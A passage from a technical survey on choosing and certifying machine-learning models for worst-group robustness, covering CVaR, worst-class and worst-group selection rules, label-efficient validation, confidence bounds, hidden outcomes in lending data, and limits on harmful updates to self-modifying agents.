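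Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later test in *Change is Hard*. They trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets and compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training. None of the rules used group labels, and CVaR was not among them. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy four of the rules lost on average, compared with an oracle that uses the test set.

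| Selection rule | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy (mean over classes) | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Lowest average cross-entropy | 18.1 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy treats each class as a group, so it needs only the ordinary labels. It had the smallest average shortfall of the 14 rules and did best on 10 of the 12 datasets. This doesn't contradict the impossibility argument, because the rule relies on the assumption that the worst group belongs to the class on which the model does worst. That is a good guess on CelebA. A model can be 95% accurate overall and still miss many blond people, and its accuracy on the blond class will show this.

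The Waterbirds result is less impressive than it looks, because the validation set was balanced by someone who knew the groups. Half of its waterbirds are on land, so accuracy on waterbirds gives that group half the weight.

Average cross-entropy is CVaR at $\alpha = 1$, and it did about as badly as average accuracy. CVaR at a moderate $\alpha$ might do little better, because for an accurate model it is nearly the average loss divided by $\alpha$. This is an inference from the formula, not a result from Yang and colleagues.

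Their benchmark also tests CVaR training without group labels at any stage. With settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, CVaR DRO beat ERM on Waterbirds (75.5% vs. 69.1%) and CelebA (60.2% vs. 57.6%), but was far behind on MultiNLI (48.2% vs. 66.4%). Its mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 57.8%, compared with 59.9% for ERM. A better selection rule could improve CVaR DRO's results only where training had produced a better checkpoint to select.

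Researchers who train with CVaR often select models by a different criterion. In their 2026 experiment on CivilComments-WILDS, Chen and colleagues chose the training $\alpha$ by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, and the epoch by lowest average loss. Kim, Jo and Chae did choose the settings in their survival study by validation tail loss, but they had no oracle for comparison.

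### When validation CVaR is still useful

CVaR is more useful for screening checkpoints than for ranking them. A checkpoint whose CVaR is several times that of the others is making very confident mistakes on a sizeable share of the data, and someone should look at those examples before deploying it. One can then choose among the remaining checkpoints by another rule, such as worst-class accuracy.

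This veto is a matter of caution, not proof. For groups that partition the data and non-negative losses,

$$R_{\max} \ge R \ge \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha,$$

so the average loss is always at least as good as CVaR for proving that some group does badly. Suppose the highest acceptable group risk is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. CVaR would have to exceed 5 to prove that a model fails, and by then the average loss would already exceed 0.5. A veto can also remove a good model. A limit of 1.2 at $\alpha = 0.1$ would reject model Q and keep P, although Q's worst-group risk is half as high. If the tail turns out to consist of mislabelled examples, the veto should not apply.

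Selecting the model with the lowest CVaR is also reasonable when the conditions for CVaR to agree with worst-group risk hold. The easiest condition to check is that validation CVaR is close to zero at an $\alpha$ no larger than the smallest group's share. Checking the others, that losses are nearly constant within groups or that the tail set is the worst group for every candidate, requires group labels on at least a sample.

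### Checking a selection

Several inexpensive checks can expose a bad choice without group labels:

- Score the candidates again at half and at twice the chosen $\alpha$, and with squared error in place of cross-entropy. If the winner changes, the settings decided the result.
- Rescale each model's outputs before scoring, so that differences in confidence matter less.
- Remove the highest 0.5% of each model's losses and rank the models again. A different winner suggests that a few outliers determined the order.
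- Draw new validation sets from the existing one, with replacement, and count how often the same checkpoint wins.
- Compare the tail sets of the two best candidates. If they have few examples in common, the two CVaR values describe different people, as they did for P and Q.
- Compare accuracy on each class. A winner that is much worse than the runner-up on a rare class is a poor choice if the vulnerable groups are likely to belong to that class.

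Checking directly whether validation CVaR selects models with high worst-group accuracy requires group labels, but these can come from an earlier project or a similar dataset. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking a set of models twice, by the selection rule on validation data and by worst-group accuracy on test data, and measuring how similar the two rankings are. The paper uses this method to compare rules that depend on group labels, but it also works for CVaR. Computing the same similarity for average accuracy and worst-class accuracy shows whether CVaR selects models better than these simpler rules on that kind of data.

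## Selecting a model with group labels or estimated groups

If the validation data has group labels, we can rank models by worst-group accuracy directly instead of using validation CVaR as a proxy. Having these labels for validation makes a large difference even when the training method doesn't use group labels.

### What validation labels are worth

Liu and colleagues tuned CVaR DRO, JTT and Learning from Failure (LfF) twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy (oracle selection). None of these methods uses group labels in training. LfF trains a deliberately biased model and trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that are hard for the biased model. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

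| | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Oracle selection raised CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds and 28 on CelebA, and the other two robust methods gained more. JTT's 11-point lead over CVaR DRO on Waterbirds depends on oracle selection, because the two methods are only half a point apart when tuned by average accuracy. ERM with oracle selection reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, higher than any of the three robust methods tuned by average accuracy. Someone who can obtain a few group labels should therefore probably use them for model selection before trying a new training method.

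Tuning by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which reduce the effect of reweighting.

### How few labels can be enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller parts of the two validation sets, again by worst-group accuracy.

| Share of the validation set used | All | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
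| CelebA | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |

A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, of which about 13 show waterbirds on land. A twentieth of the CelebA set is 993 images, of which only eight or nine show blond men. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply only with about 60 Waterbirds images, and it was still well above the 62.5% from tuning by average accuracy.

Such small samples probably worked because the settings differed so much in accuracy. With 13 images and a true accuracy of 87%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 9 points. That is usually small enough to distinguish a setting with 87% accuracy from one with 62%, but not from one with 84%. The results have no error bars, so luck may also have contributed.

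If the group's share of the population is known, there is a cheaper way to estimate its error rate, which is to label only the model's mistakes. Write $e$ for the overall error rate and $p_g$ for the group's share. Then

$$\text{error rate in } g = \frac{e \times \text{(share of the errors that belong to } g)}{p_g}.$$

A model with an error rate of 4.4% misclassifies about 870 of the 19,867 CelebA validation images. If blond men make up 10% of those errors and 0.85% of all the images, the model's error rate on blond men is 0.044 × 0.10 / 0.0085, or about 52%. Comparing several models this way requires group labels for every image that at least one of them misclassifies.

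### Noise in a worst-group score

If a group has $n$ validation examples and the model's true accuracy on the group is $p$, the measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 80%, this is 4 percentage points, so about 95% of samples would give a value between 72% and 88%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 examples, and reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600.

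Comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests, because the models are tested on the same examples. Suppose two models disagree on 10 of the 100 examples, and one is right on seven of these and the other on three. Their accuracies differ by 4 points, with a standard error of about 3. With a separate sample for each model, the standard error would be nearly 6.

Taking the minimum over groups biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, with 100 examples per group. By chance, the lowest of the four measured scores averages about 76%. With 16 separate groups, it averages about 73%. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, estimate the expected drop for $m$ groups as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group scores. For normally distributed scores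 this is an upper limit, which for four groups is 1.67σ, compared with an exact value of 1.03σ.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) give a measured example from conformal prediction in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of labels that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. They set a separate threshold for each of four groups, so all had the same target rate and most of the remaining differences were noise. The lowest measured rate was still 1.8 to 4.5 points below the average of the four.

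Picking the best of many models biases the winner's score upward. If 20 models are all 80% accurate on a group and make independent errors, the best score on 100 examples from that group averages about 87%. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias, but it still grows with the number of candidates.

Selecting a model by worst-group accuracy combines an upward bias from taking the highest score across models with a downward bias from taking the lowest score across groups, and the two can offset each other. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, the highest worst-group score averages about 81%. That is close to the true accuracy, even though chance alone decided which model won. Scoring the winner on labelled data not used for selection removes the upward bias. The downward bias remains unless we also choose in advance which group to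 measure.

### When average loss is the safer criterion

With very few labels, noise can make selection by worst-group loss worse than selection by average loss, even when the aim is a low worst-group loss. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) tested this in a simulation where the two criteria favoured different solutions. With 26,000 training points, tuning by worst-group loss led to a lower worst-group loss than tuning by average loss. With 260 points it was unreliable, and for one randomised algorithm it led to a higher worst-group loss. The paper recommends tuning for the target measure when validation data are plentiful, and says that average loss is often more reliable when validation data are scarce.

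This can be reconciled with the Waterbirds results, where 119 labelled images were enough and tuning by average accuracy lost 24 points, because the number of labels needed depends on how much the candidates differ. With a small sample, worst-group selection works if some candidates are tens of points worse than others, but is close to random if they all lie within a few points.

### Separating real gains from chance

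Work on prompt optimisation offers a way to measure how much of a gain is due to chance. Prompt optimisation software searches for the instruction that makes a language model most accurate on a task. The selection problem is the same as for trained networks, except that the candidates are prompts. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared up to 36 prompts with a starting prompt on each of three datasets. They scored each prompt by its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two classes) in its worst group. The groups were eight identities in CivilComments, ten genres in MultiNLI and six languages in a multilingual toxicity dataset.

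They estimated the gain to expect from chance as follows:

1. Draw a new test set from the existing one, with replacement, and compute every prompt's gain over the starting prompt.
2. Subtract the prompt's gain on the original test set. What is left is noise, as if no prompt were better than the starting one.
3. Record the largest of these values.
4. Repeat 4,000 times and take the average.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
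|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain (points) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Average best gain from chance alone | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of a gain this large by chance | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

Only the MultiNLI gain is hard to explain by chance. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 prompts with no real effect would gain on average.

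Dividing the data into groups accounts for much of this noise. The gain due to chance was about three times as large for the worst group as for balanced accuracy on the whole test set. Marchenko and Somov also split the MultiNLI examples into random groups without changing the predictions. When all the examples were in one group, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts showed a significant gain, but with ten random groups, typically none did. If the number of labelled examples is fixed, adding groups makes real improvements harder to detect.

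The minimum can also hide an improvement on the group that was worst at the start. One prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. The gain on Amharic was significant, while the drop on German was within the noise. The gain on the initially worst group is therefore worth recording along with the change in the minimum.

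### Averaging the worst few groups

The average accuracy of the worst few groups is a less noisy criterion. Mussard and colleagues tested it on image datasets they made by redrawing photographs in different visual styles. Each combination of class and style is a group, and each class appears mostly in one style in the training data. They tuned a method that discards training images until all groups are the same size, and ranked its settings in three ways. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, averaged over six datasets.

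| Number of groups | Tuned by average accuracy | Tuned by the worst group | Tuned by the three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| 16 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| 64 | 43.8 | 43.3 | 47.3 |

With 64 groups, tuning by the three worst groups beat tuning by the single worst group on five of the six datasets. The average lead was 4 points, or 2.8 without the bird dataset, where it was 10. Even tuning by average accuracy beat tuning by worst-group accuracy on four of the six. With 4 or 16 groups, the results were mixed. Mussard and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the hyperparameter search. On the hardest datasets, at least one group scores close to zero under most settings, so the worst-group score barely helps the search tell which settings are better.

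Measured in errors, this criterion is CVaR over groups at $\alpha = 3/64$, with equal weight on every group. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) earlier proposed a version with unequal weights in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*. Their version sums the losses of the $k$ worst groups after multiplying the $i$-th worst loss by $1/\log_2(i+1)$, so the first three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5.

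Averaging over groups reduces the noise but changes what we select for. Marchenko and Somov checked whether differences between prompts on one half of the test data held up on the other half. On CivilComments, 60% of the differences held up when prompts were scored by the worst group, 69% when they were scored by the average over the worst quarter of groups, and 89% when they were scored by the mean over all groups. But the worst-quarter average and the other smoothed scores ranked the CivilComments prompts almost exactly as the mean did, and agreed much less with the worst-group score. On MultiNLI, where prompts tended to help or harm all genres together, the worst-quarter ranking stayed close to the worst-group ranking and was more stable. Averaging is therefore safest when the weak groups tend to improve together.

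### Worst-class accuracy

Without group labels, the simplest substitute for worst-group accuracy is worst-class accuracy, which came closest to the oracle in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. It can rank models well but still estimate worst-group accuracy poorly. On CelebA, ERM classified 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men correctly. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in the training set. At that proportion, accuracy for the blond class is about 87%, roughly 40 points above the worst-group accuracy.

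The rule is less useful when the difference between groups has little to do with the class. In Marchenko and Somov's CivilComments experiment, 14 of the 36 prompts significantly raised worst-class accuracy, by up to 5.5 points. None significantly improved balanced accuracy on the whole test set, balanced accuracy for the worst identity, or accuracy on the worst combination of identity and label. The prompts had mainly changed how readily the model labeled a comment toxic, which helps one class at the expense of the other. If worst-class accuracy rises and balanced accuracy does not, the model's decision threshold has probably just shifted.

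### Groups from features or a predicted attribute

One can also estimate the groups and select the model by its accuracy on the worst estimated group. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) clusters the internal features of an ERM model, runs group DRO on the clusters, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest worst-cluster validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy is 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM without group labels. These gains combine the effects of training and selection, so they don't show how well worst-cluster accuracy ranks models.

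If some data have labels for an attribute such as background or gender, a small classifier can predict the attribute for the rest. Octadion and colleagues trained such a classifier on a network's features and used the predicted groups to set conformal thresholds. In 30 of 34 combinations of dataset, network and training method, the worst group's coverage (the rate at which its prediction sets contained the right label) was within 2 points of its coverage with the true groups. They did not use the predicted groups to select models, and they needed attribute labels for the training data.

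Even a small share of wrong group assignments can matter for model selection, because outsiders can make up much of a rare predicted group. Suppose a model is 50% accurate on a group with a 1% share and 97% accurate on everyone else. An attribute classifier finds every member of the group but also puts 1% of the other people in it. About half the predicted group is then outsiders, and the model's measured accuracy on it is 73%.

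Predicting gender or race also gives people a sensitive label that they did not provide and that may be wrong. Octadion and colleagues recommend this only if an organisation already lawfully holds the attribute, or if it uses the predictions only to audit its own system and they never affect decisions about individuals.

### Groups from a model's errors

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, infer the groups from the mistakes of a briefly trained model, as JTT does, but also use them for validation. On Waterbirds, their method works as follows:

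1. Train a network for one epoch to tell waterbirds from landbirds.
2. Split the training images of each class into an easy set, which the network classified correctly, and a hard set, which it got wrong. This gives four estimated groups.
3. Continue training with four outputs, one for each estimated group. The highest output determines the prediction, so both "easy waterbird" and "hard waterbird" count as waterbird.
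4. Sort the validation images by their predicted group and compute the accuracy in each. The lowest of the four values is the pseudo worst-group accuracy.
5. Keep the checkpoint where this value is highest.

The method can also split the groups again, and it uses the same score to decide whether to keep the extra split.

Step 2 relies on the first network using the background as a shortcut. Suppose 95% of images have the usual background for their class, and the network's prediction follows the background in all but a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. The share of the network's errors that come from images with the unusual background is then

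$$\frac{0.05\,(1-\varepsilon)}{0.05\,(1-\varepsilon) + 0.95\,\varepsilon}.$$

This is 72% with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ but only 32% with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In the trained model, the hard outputs for the correct class included 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land.

Garg and colleagues measured how well the pseudo score on validation data tracked true worst-group accuracy on held-out data across training epochs. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the two measures rank the checkpoints in the same order.

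| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 |
| Digits with few 8s | 0.43 |

These correlations compare checkpoints of the same model. Both scores are likely to rise as training proceeds, which by itself produces a high correlation, so the correlations are weaker evidence that the score can be used to choose between good checkpoints or between different training methods. The final results are more encouraging. When the pseudo score was also used to select hyperparameters, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT with oracle selection. On Waterbirds, though, the method again benefited from the balanced validation set.

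The pseudo score cannot replace an estimate of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA it averaged about 70% on the validation data, while the true worst-group accuracy on the test data was 86%. The two measure different things because the model's own prediction determines each validation image's estimated group. If the model misclassifies a waterbird on land as an easy landbird, the error is counted in the large group of easy landbirds, where it has little effect.

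The correlation was weak for digits with few 8s because the rare 8s were not especially hard. ERM already had a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%. The first network classified many of the 8s correctly, so the hard set did not correspond to the rare group. Mislabelled examples could cause a similar problem.

### Choosing a selection rule

The right rule depends mainly on which labels the validation data have:

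- If the smallest group has several hundred labelled examples, rank the models by worst-group accuracy. With dozens of groups, average the worst three or so. Use resampling to estimate the gain to expect from chance, and score the winner on labelled data that you have kept aside.
- If the smallest group has only ten to a hundred labelled examples, keep the list of candidates short and use worst-group accuracy to eliminate those that are tens of points behind. Choose among the rest by worst-class accuracy or average loss, or label more of the images on which they disagree.
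- If there are only class labels, start with worst-class accuracy and check that balanced accuracy doesn't fall. Where a shortcut such as the background is likely, compute a worst-group score on estimated groups as well. If the two scores favour different models, group labels for a few hundred examples are worth the cost. With no reason to connect the weak groups to a class or a shortcut, average accuracy is the default.
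- If there are no labels at all, we can compute neither accuracy nor CVaR, so someone has to label some examples. When two classifiers make the same prediction, the example can't affect which of them is more accurate on a group. The examples on which their predictions differ are the ones to label first.

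## Reporting CVaR as a guarantee for unnamed groups

CVaR is more useful for certifying one chosen model than for ranking several. The gap between CVaR and worst-group risk differs between models, so the model with the lowest CVaR may not have the lowest worst-group risk. Certification requires only an upper bound. If a model's CVaR at $\alpha$ is within an acceptable limit, so is the average loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, named or not.

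A CVaR above the limit does not mean that any particular group's average loss is above it. Model Q's CVaR of 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$ means only that some tenth of the population has an average loss of 1.5, and that tenth may consist only of scattered mislabelled examples.

A CVaR certificate needs no correction for the number of groups, and it applies even to groups chosen after seeing the results. It also covers a future population with a different mix of examples, as long as no kind of example becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. It does not cover people missing from the population that supplied the data, such as patients at a new hospital.

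### Estimating CVaR on held-out data

The certificate requires a random sample from the population in which the model will be used. The procedure is:

1. Fix the model, the loss, $\alpha$, the acceptable limit and the confidence level.
2. Compute the loss on each of $n$ held-out examples.
3. Average the highest $\alpha n$ losses, with a fractional weight on the last one if $\alpha n$ isn't a whole number.
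4. Add an allowance for sampling error, which gives an upper confidence bound.
5. Issue the certificate only if this bound is within the limit.

Step 4 matters because the sample value is slightly too low on average and can be much too low by chance. For losses between 0 and 1, Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, proved a suitable inequality. Write $C$ for the true CVaR, $\hat C$ for the sample value and $L = \ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha n)$. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

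$$C \le \hat C + \max\big(\sqrt{2.4\,C L},\ 3L\big) + C\Big(\sqrt{L/2} + L/3\Big).$$

$C$ appears on both sides, so the upper confidence bound is the largest value of $C$ that satisfies the inequality. With 10,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a sample value of 0.10, the 95% bound is 0.142.

The error is of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ because only about $\alpha n$ examples are in the tail. Cai and colleagues show that no estimator can improve on this order in the worst case. Their proof uses two populations with zero-one losses, whose error rates differ by a small constant times $\sqrt{\alpha/n}$. A sample of $n$ examples can't reliably distinguish the two, but their CVaRs are the error rates divided by $\alpha$, so they differ by the same constant times $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$.

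A simpler method uses a separate sample to choose the threshold $t$ in the minimisation formula. For any fixed $t$, the mean of $t + (\ell - t)_+/\alpha$ is at least CVaR, so an upper confidence bound for that mean is also one for CVaR. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound but uses only the range of the values. With 10,000 examples and a threshold of 0.05, it would add about 0.12 to the sample mean at $\alpha = 0.1$ and more than 1 at $\alpha = 0.01$. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) compares several bounds for the mean of a bounded loss and recommends one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which adapts to the spread of the data.

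To report CVaR at several tail fractions, one can instead use the method from *Quantile Risk Control* (2022). It puts a confidence bound on the whole loss distribution, so the resulting upper bounds on CVaR hold simultaneously for every $\alpha$. However, *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that this approach often overestimates the risk.

All these methods need an upper limit on the loss, since a rare, enormous loss could be missing from the sample and still account for most of the true CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived an upper bound on CVaR that was usually tighter in their experiments than an earlier one by David Brown. The paper wrongly stated that the new bound did not depend on the upper limit of the loss. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*,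 corrected this to say that the bound does not depend on the lower limit.

Cross-entropy is unbounded, so a certificate requires a capped version of it, a bounded loss such as squared error, or an assumption about how heavy the tail is. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* gives a bound under a tail assumption, but its error is proportional to $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$. Even in the most favourable case, where the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, going from $\alpha = 0.1$ to $0.01$ takes 100 times as many examples for the same error.

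### How many examples a certificate needs

Suppose the limit is 0.2, the confidence level is 95% and we expect a sample CVaR of 0.10. We set $C = 0.2$ and $\hat C = 0.10$ in the inequality of Mhammedi and colleagues and solve for $L$, which gives 0.0141. At this confidence level $\delta$ is 0.025 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 3.69, so $\alpha n$ must be about 262. The table repeats the calculation for sample values closer to the limit.

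| Sample CVaR | Examples needed in the tail | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 262 | 2,620 | 26,200 |
| 0.15 | 1,040 | 10,400 | 104,000 |
| 0.18 | 6,440 | 64,400 | 644,000 |

Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller requires ten times as many examples, and a model whose CVaR is close to the limit needs far more examples than one whose CVaR is well below it. The Waterbirds validation set has only 13 images in the tail at $\alpha = 0.011$, so the upper bound would be above 1 even if the sample CVaR were zero.

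Failing to get a certificate may just mean that there is too little data. To show that the true CVaR exceeds the limit, we need a lower confidence bound. Cai and colleagues give a two-sided bound, for which the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(2/\beta)}{\alpha n}} + \frac{15\ln(2/\beta)}{\alpha n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \beta$, provided $n \ge 25\ln(2/\beta)$. It is much looser: an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence takes 20,700 examples at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 207,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

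### Why the data must not have chosen the model

The inequality assumes that the model was chosen without using the certification data. If we choose the model with the lowest CVaR on those data, we favour models that scored well by chance, and the stated confidence is too high. The safest approach is to select the model on one held-out set and certify it on another.

If there is only one held-out set, we can correct for the number of candidates. With $N$ models, we allow each bound $1/N$ of the total failure probability, so that all the bounds hold together, including the selected model's. For 20 candidates at 95% confidence, $\ln 40$ becomes $\ln 800$, which requires 1.8 times as many examples. For 1,000 candidates, the factor is 2.9. $N$ has to include every checkpoint and setting that we used the held-out data to rule out.

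This correction doesn't work for a model trained on the certification data, because training searches over infinitely many candidates. PAC-Bayesian bounds allow for such a search. They apply to a probability distribution over models, and they grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and one chosen before seeing the data. In the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues, the error shrinks when the sample CVaR is small, but one term is at least 5.4 times the divergence divided by $\alpha n$. With 10,000 examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a divergence of 1,000, that term alone is at least 5.4, while the loss cannot exceed 1.

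Atbir and colleagues proved bounds for a single model drawn from the trained distribution, which is closer to what people deploy. Their bound for CVaR over groups assumes a known list of groups that partition the data, so it gives no guarantee for unnamed groups.

Their other bound treats each example as its own group and limits the difference between a sample's CVaR and the average CVaR of samples of that size. That average is slightly below the population's CVaR, so a certificate for unnamed groups would need a further allowance for the bias. The error term is also proportional to $1/\alpha$. With 10,000 examples and no allowance for training, it is 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

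In their experiments, Atbir and colleagues used half of the training data to learn the starting distribution and the other half to adjust it and compute the bound. The learning rate for the adjustment was only $10^{-8}$, so the second half was almost a held-out set.

### Why error rates give weak certificates

With zero-one loss, CVaR is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. A model with a 5% error rate therefore has a CVaR of 1 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so the certificate gives only the trivial bound of 100% on any group's error rate. No tighter bound is possible without further assumptions, because a group that makes up 5% of the population could contain all the errors.

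The overall error rate must be at most 0.5% to certify that no group making up 5% of the population has an error rate above 10%. For groups making up 1%, it must be at most 0.1%, and a sample with no errors would need about 3,000 examples to establish that at 95% confidence.

In a two-class problem, using squared error doesn't give a tighter limit on a group's error rate than using classification error directly. Every misclassified example has a squared error of at least 0.25, so a group's error rate is at most four times its average squared error. The same inequality holds for CVaR, so four times the CVaR of squared error is never below the CVaR of classification error. A certificate is most informative when the size of the loss itself matters, as with the error in a drug dose or the cost of a wrong forecast.

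### Limiting the damage from an update

Cai and colleagues study agents that rewrite their own prompts and code. An update can improve overall performance while ruining performance on one kind of task. A limit on the average change gives little protection against this. If the average change in expected reward is at most 0.05, a kind of task that makes up 5% of all tasks could still go from certain success to certain failure. With the same limit on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, the average change for that kind of task is at most 0.05.

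CVaR is never below the average, so limiting CVaR instead of the average preserves the paper's guarantee of overall improvement. That guarantee applies when the gains on tasks the agent used to fail outweigh the change permitted on the others. The loss is the absolute change, so a large improvement on a task the agent already handled also counts against the update.

The estimation result assumes we know the true change in expected reward on each sampled task, but an agent's success varies from run to run. Suppose an update changes nothing, every task has a 50% success rate, and we run the agent three times on each task before and after the update. The measured absolute change would average 0.31, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ would be about 0.72. This noise makes harmless updates fail the test, but on average it doesn't make harmful ones pass.

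Cai and colleagues proposed the tail limit in an appendix, but their experiments used the average change. Even under that test, only two of 288 proposed updates passed with 48 validation tasks in each setting. In a later evaluation with repeated runs, 26% to 39% of each generation method's proposals met the target.

### When some labels are hidden

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so held-out data may lack the outcomes that matter most. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) shows that even unlimited data of this kind can leave CVaR unknown. Suppose we observe a quarter of the labels, half of them 0 and half 1, and compare a model that always predicts 0 with one that always predicts 1. If every hidden label is 0, the models' CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.5$ are 0.25 and 1, respectively. If every hidden label is 1, they are 1 and 0.25.

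A certificate then needs an assumption about the hidden outcomes. Mansouri assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of the outcome differ between hidden and observed cases by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. If half the observed cases default and $\Gamma = 2$, between a third and two thirds of the hidden ones may default. Giving the label with the higher loss its highest permitted probability yields the largest possible CVaR, and giving it its lowest yields the smallest. These two values form the narrowest interval that is valid under the assumption.

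More data of the same kind reduces only part of the uncertainty. In simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of the certified interval from 0.61 to 0.15, but the part of the width caused by hidden labels stayed at 0.09. Intervals that account for sampling error hold for all candidate models at once, so they remain valid after model selection. This guarantee requires reliable limits on the errors of two auxiliary models, one for the outcome and one for whether it is observed.

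The hidden cases can change which model has the lowest CVaR. On LendingClub data from 2012, with $\alpha = 0.05$, a logistic regression with extra weight on defaults had the lowest CVaR of three models among issued loans (0.66). Its estimated CVaR among all applicants was the highest of the three (0.81), even with $\Gamma = 1$. This estimate depends on extrapolation, because nearly half the applicants had credit scores below the minimum for a loan.

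Choosing $\Gamma$ too low gives false assurance. Mansouri hid labels of loans with known outcomes, using a mechanism for which the correct $\Gamma$ was 3. No interval with $\Gamma$ below 2 contained the true CVaR. At $\Gamma = 3$, intervals that ignored sampling error contained it in only 11 to 14 of 20 trials, depending on the model and tail fraction. Widening them to account for sampling error raised this to 19 or 20.

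If the interval is too wide for a decision, the lender can try to recover some hidden outcomes. The most useful ones to recover are uncertain outcomes whose two possible labels would give very different tail losses. Recovering 16% of the hidden labels, starting with the most useful, removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty due to hidden labels at a fixed threshold, compared with 16% when the labels were chosen at random.

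Mansouri also gives an example of a good certificate for a useless model. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a squared error of 0.25 whatever happens, so its CVaR is 0.25 with no uncertainty. The fitted models had a much higher CVaR, roughly 0.85 after they had received extra labels, but their average squared error was about 0.135, just over half that of the constant forecast.

### When nobody can observe the individual loss

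When a policy changes, the relevant loss is the harm to each person, which nobody can observe because each person experiences only one of the two policies. Kallus instead computes CVaR from the average harm among people with the same recorded characteristics, and this value is never higher than the CVaR of the individual harms. A high value can therefore prove that the change harms a sizeable group, but the change may still be unsafe if the value is low.

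Kallus applied the method to a randomised experiment with unemployed people in France to assess replacing privately run job counselling with a public programme. The estimated average effect was a 1.22-percentage-point increase in the share of people who found work within six months. Yet at 90% confidence, the average effect was negative in a group containing 56% of the people. The analysis found no significant harm when Kallus used only four characteristics, including age and living in the Paris region, so the result depended on how much the data recorded about each person.

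Certifying safety also requires assuming a limit, $b$, on how far anyone's harm exceeds the average for people with the same characteristics. The CVaR of individual harms is then at most $b$ above the CVaR of the averages. The value of $b$ can't be confirmed from the data, so the report has to state and defend it. The policies must also have been assigned at random, or the recorded characteristics must account for everything that affected both the assignment and the outcome.

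### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a CVaR certificate:

- The tail fraction $\alpha$, with a note that it is the share of examples inside the tail, and the reason for choosing it.
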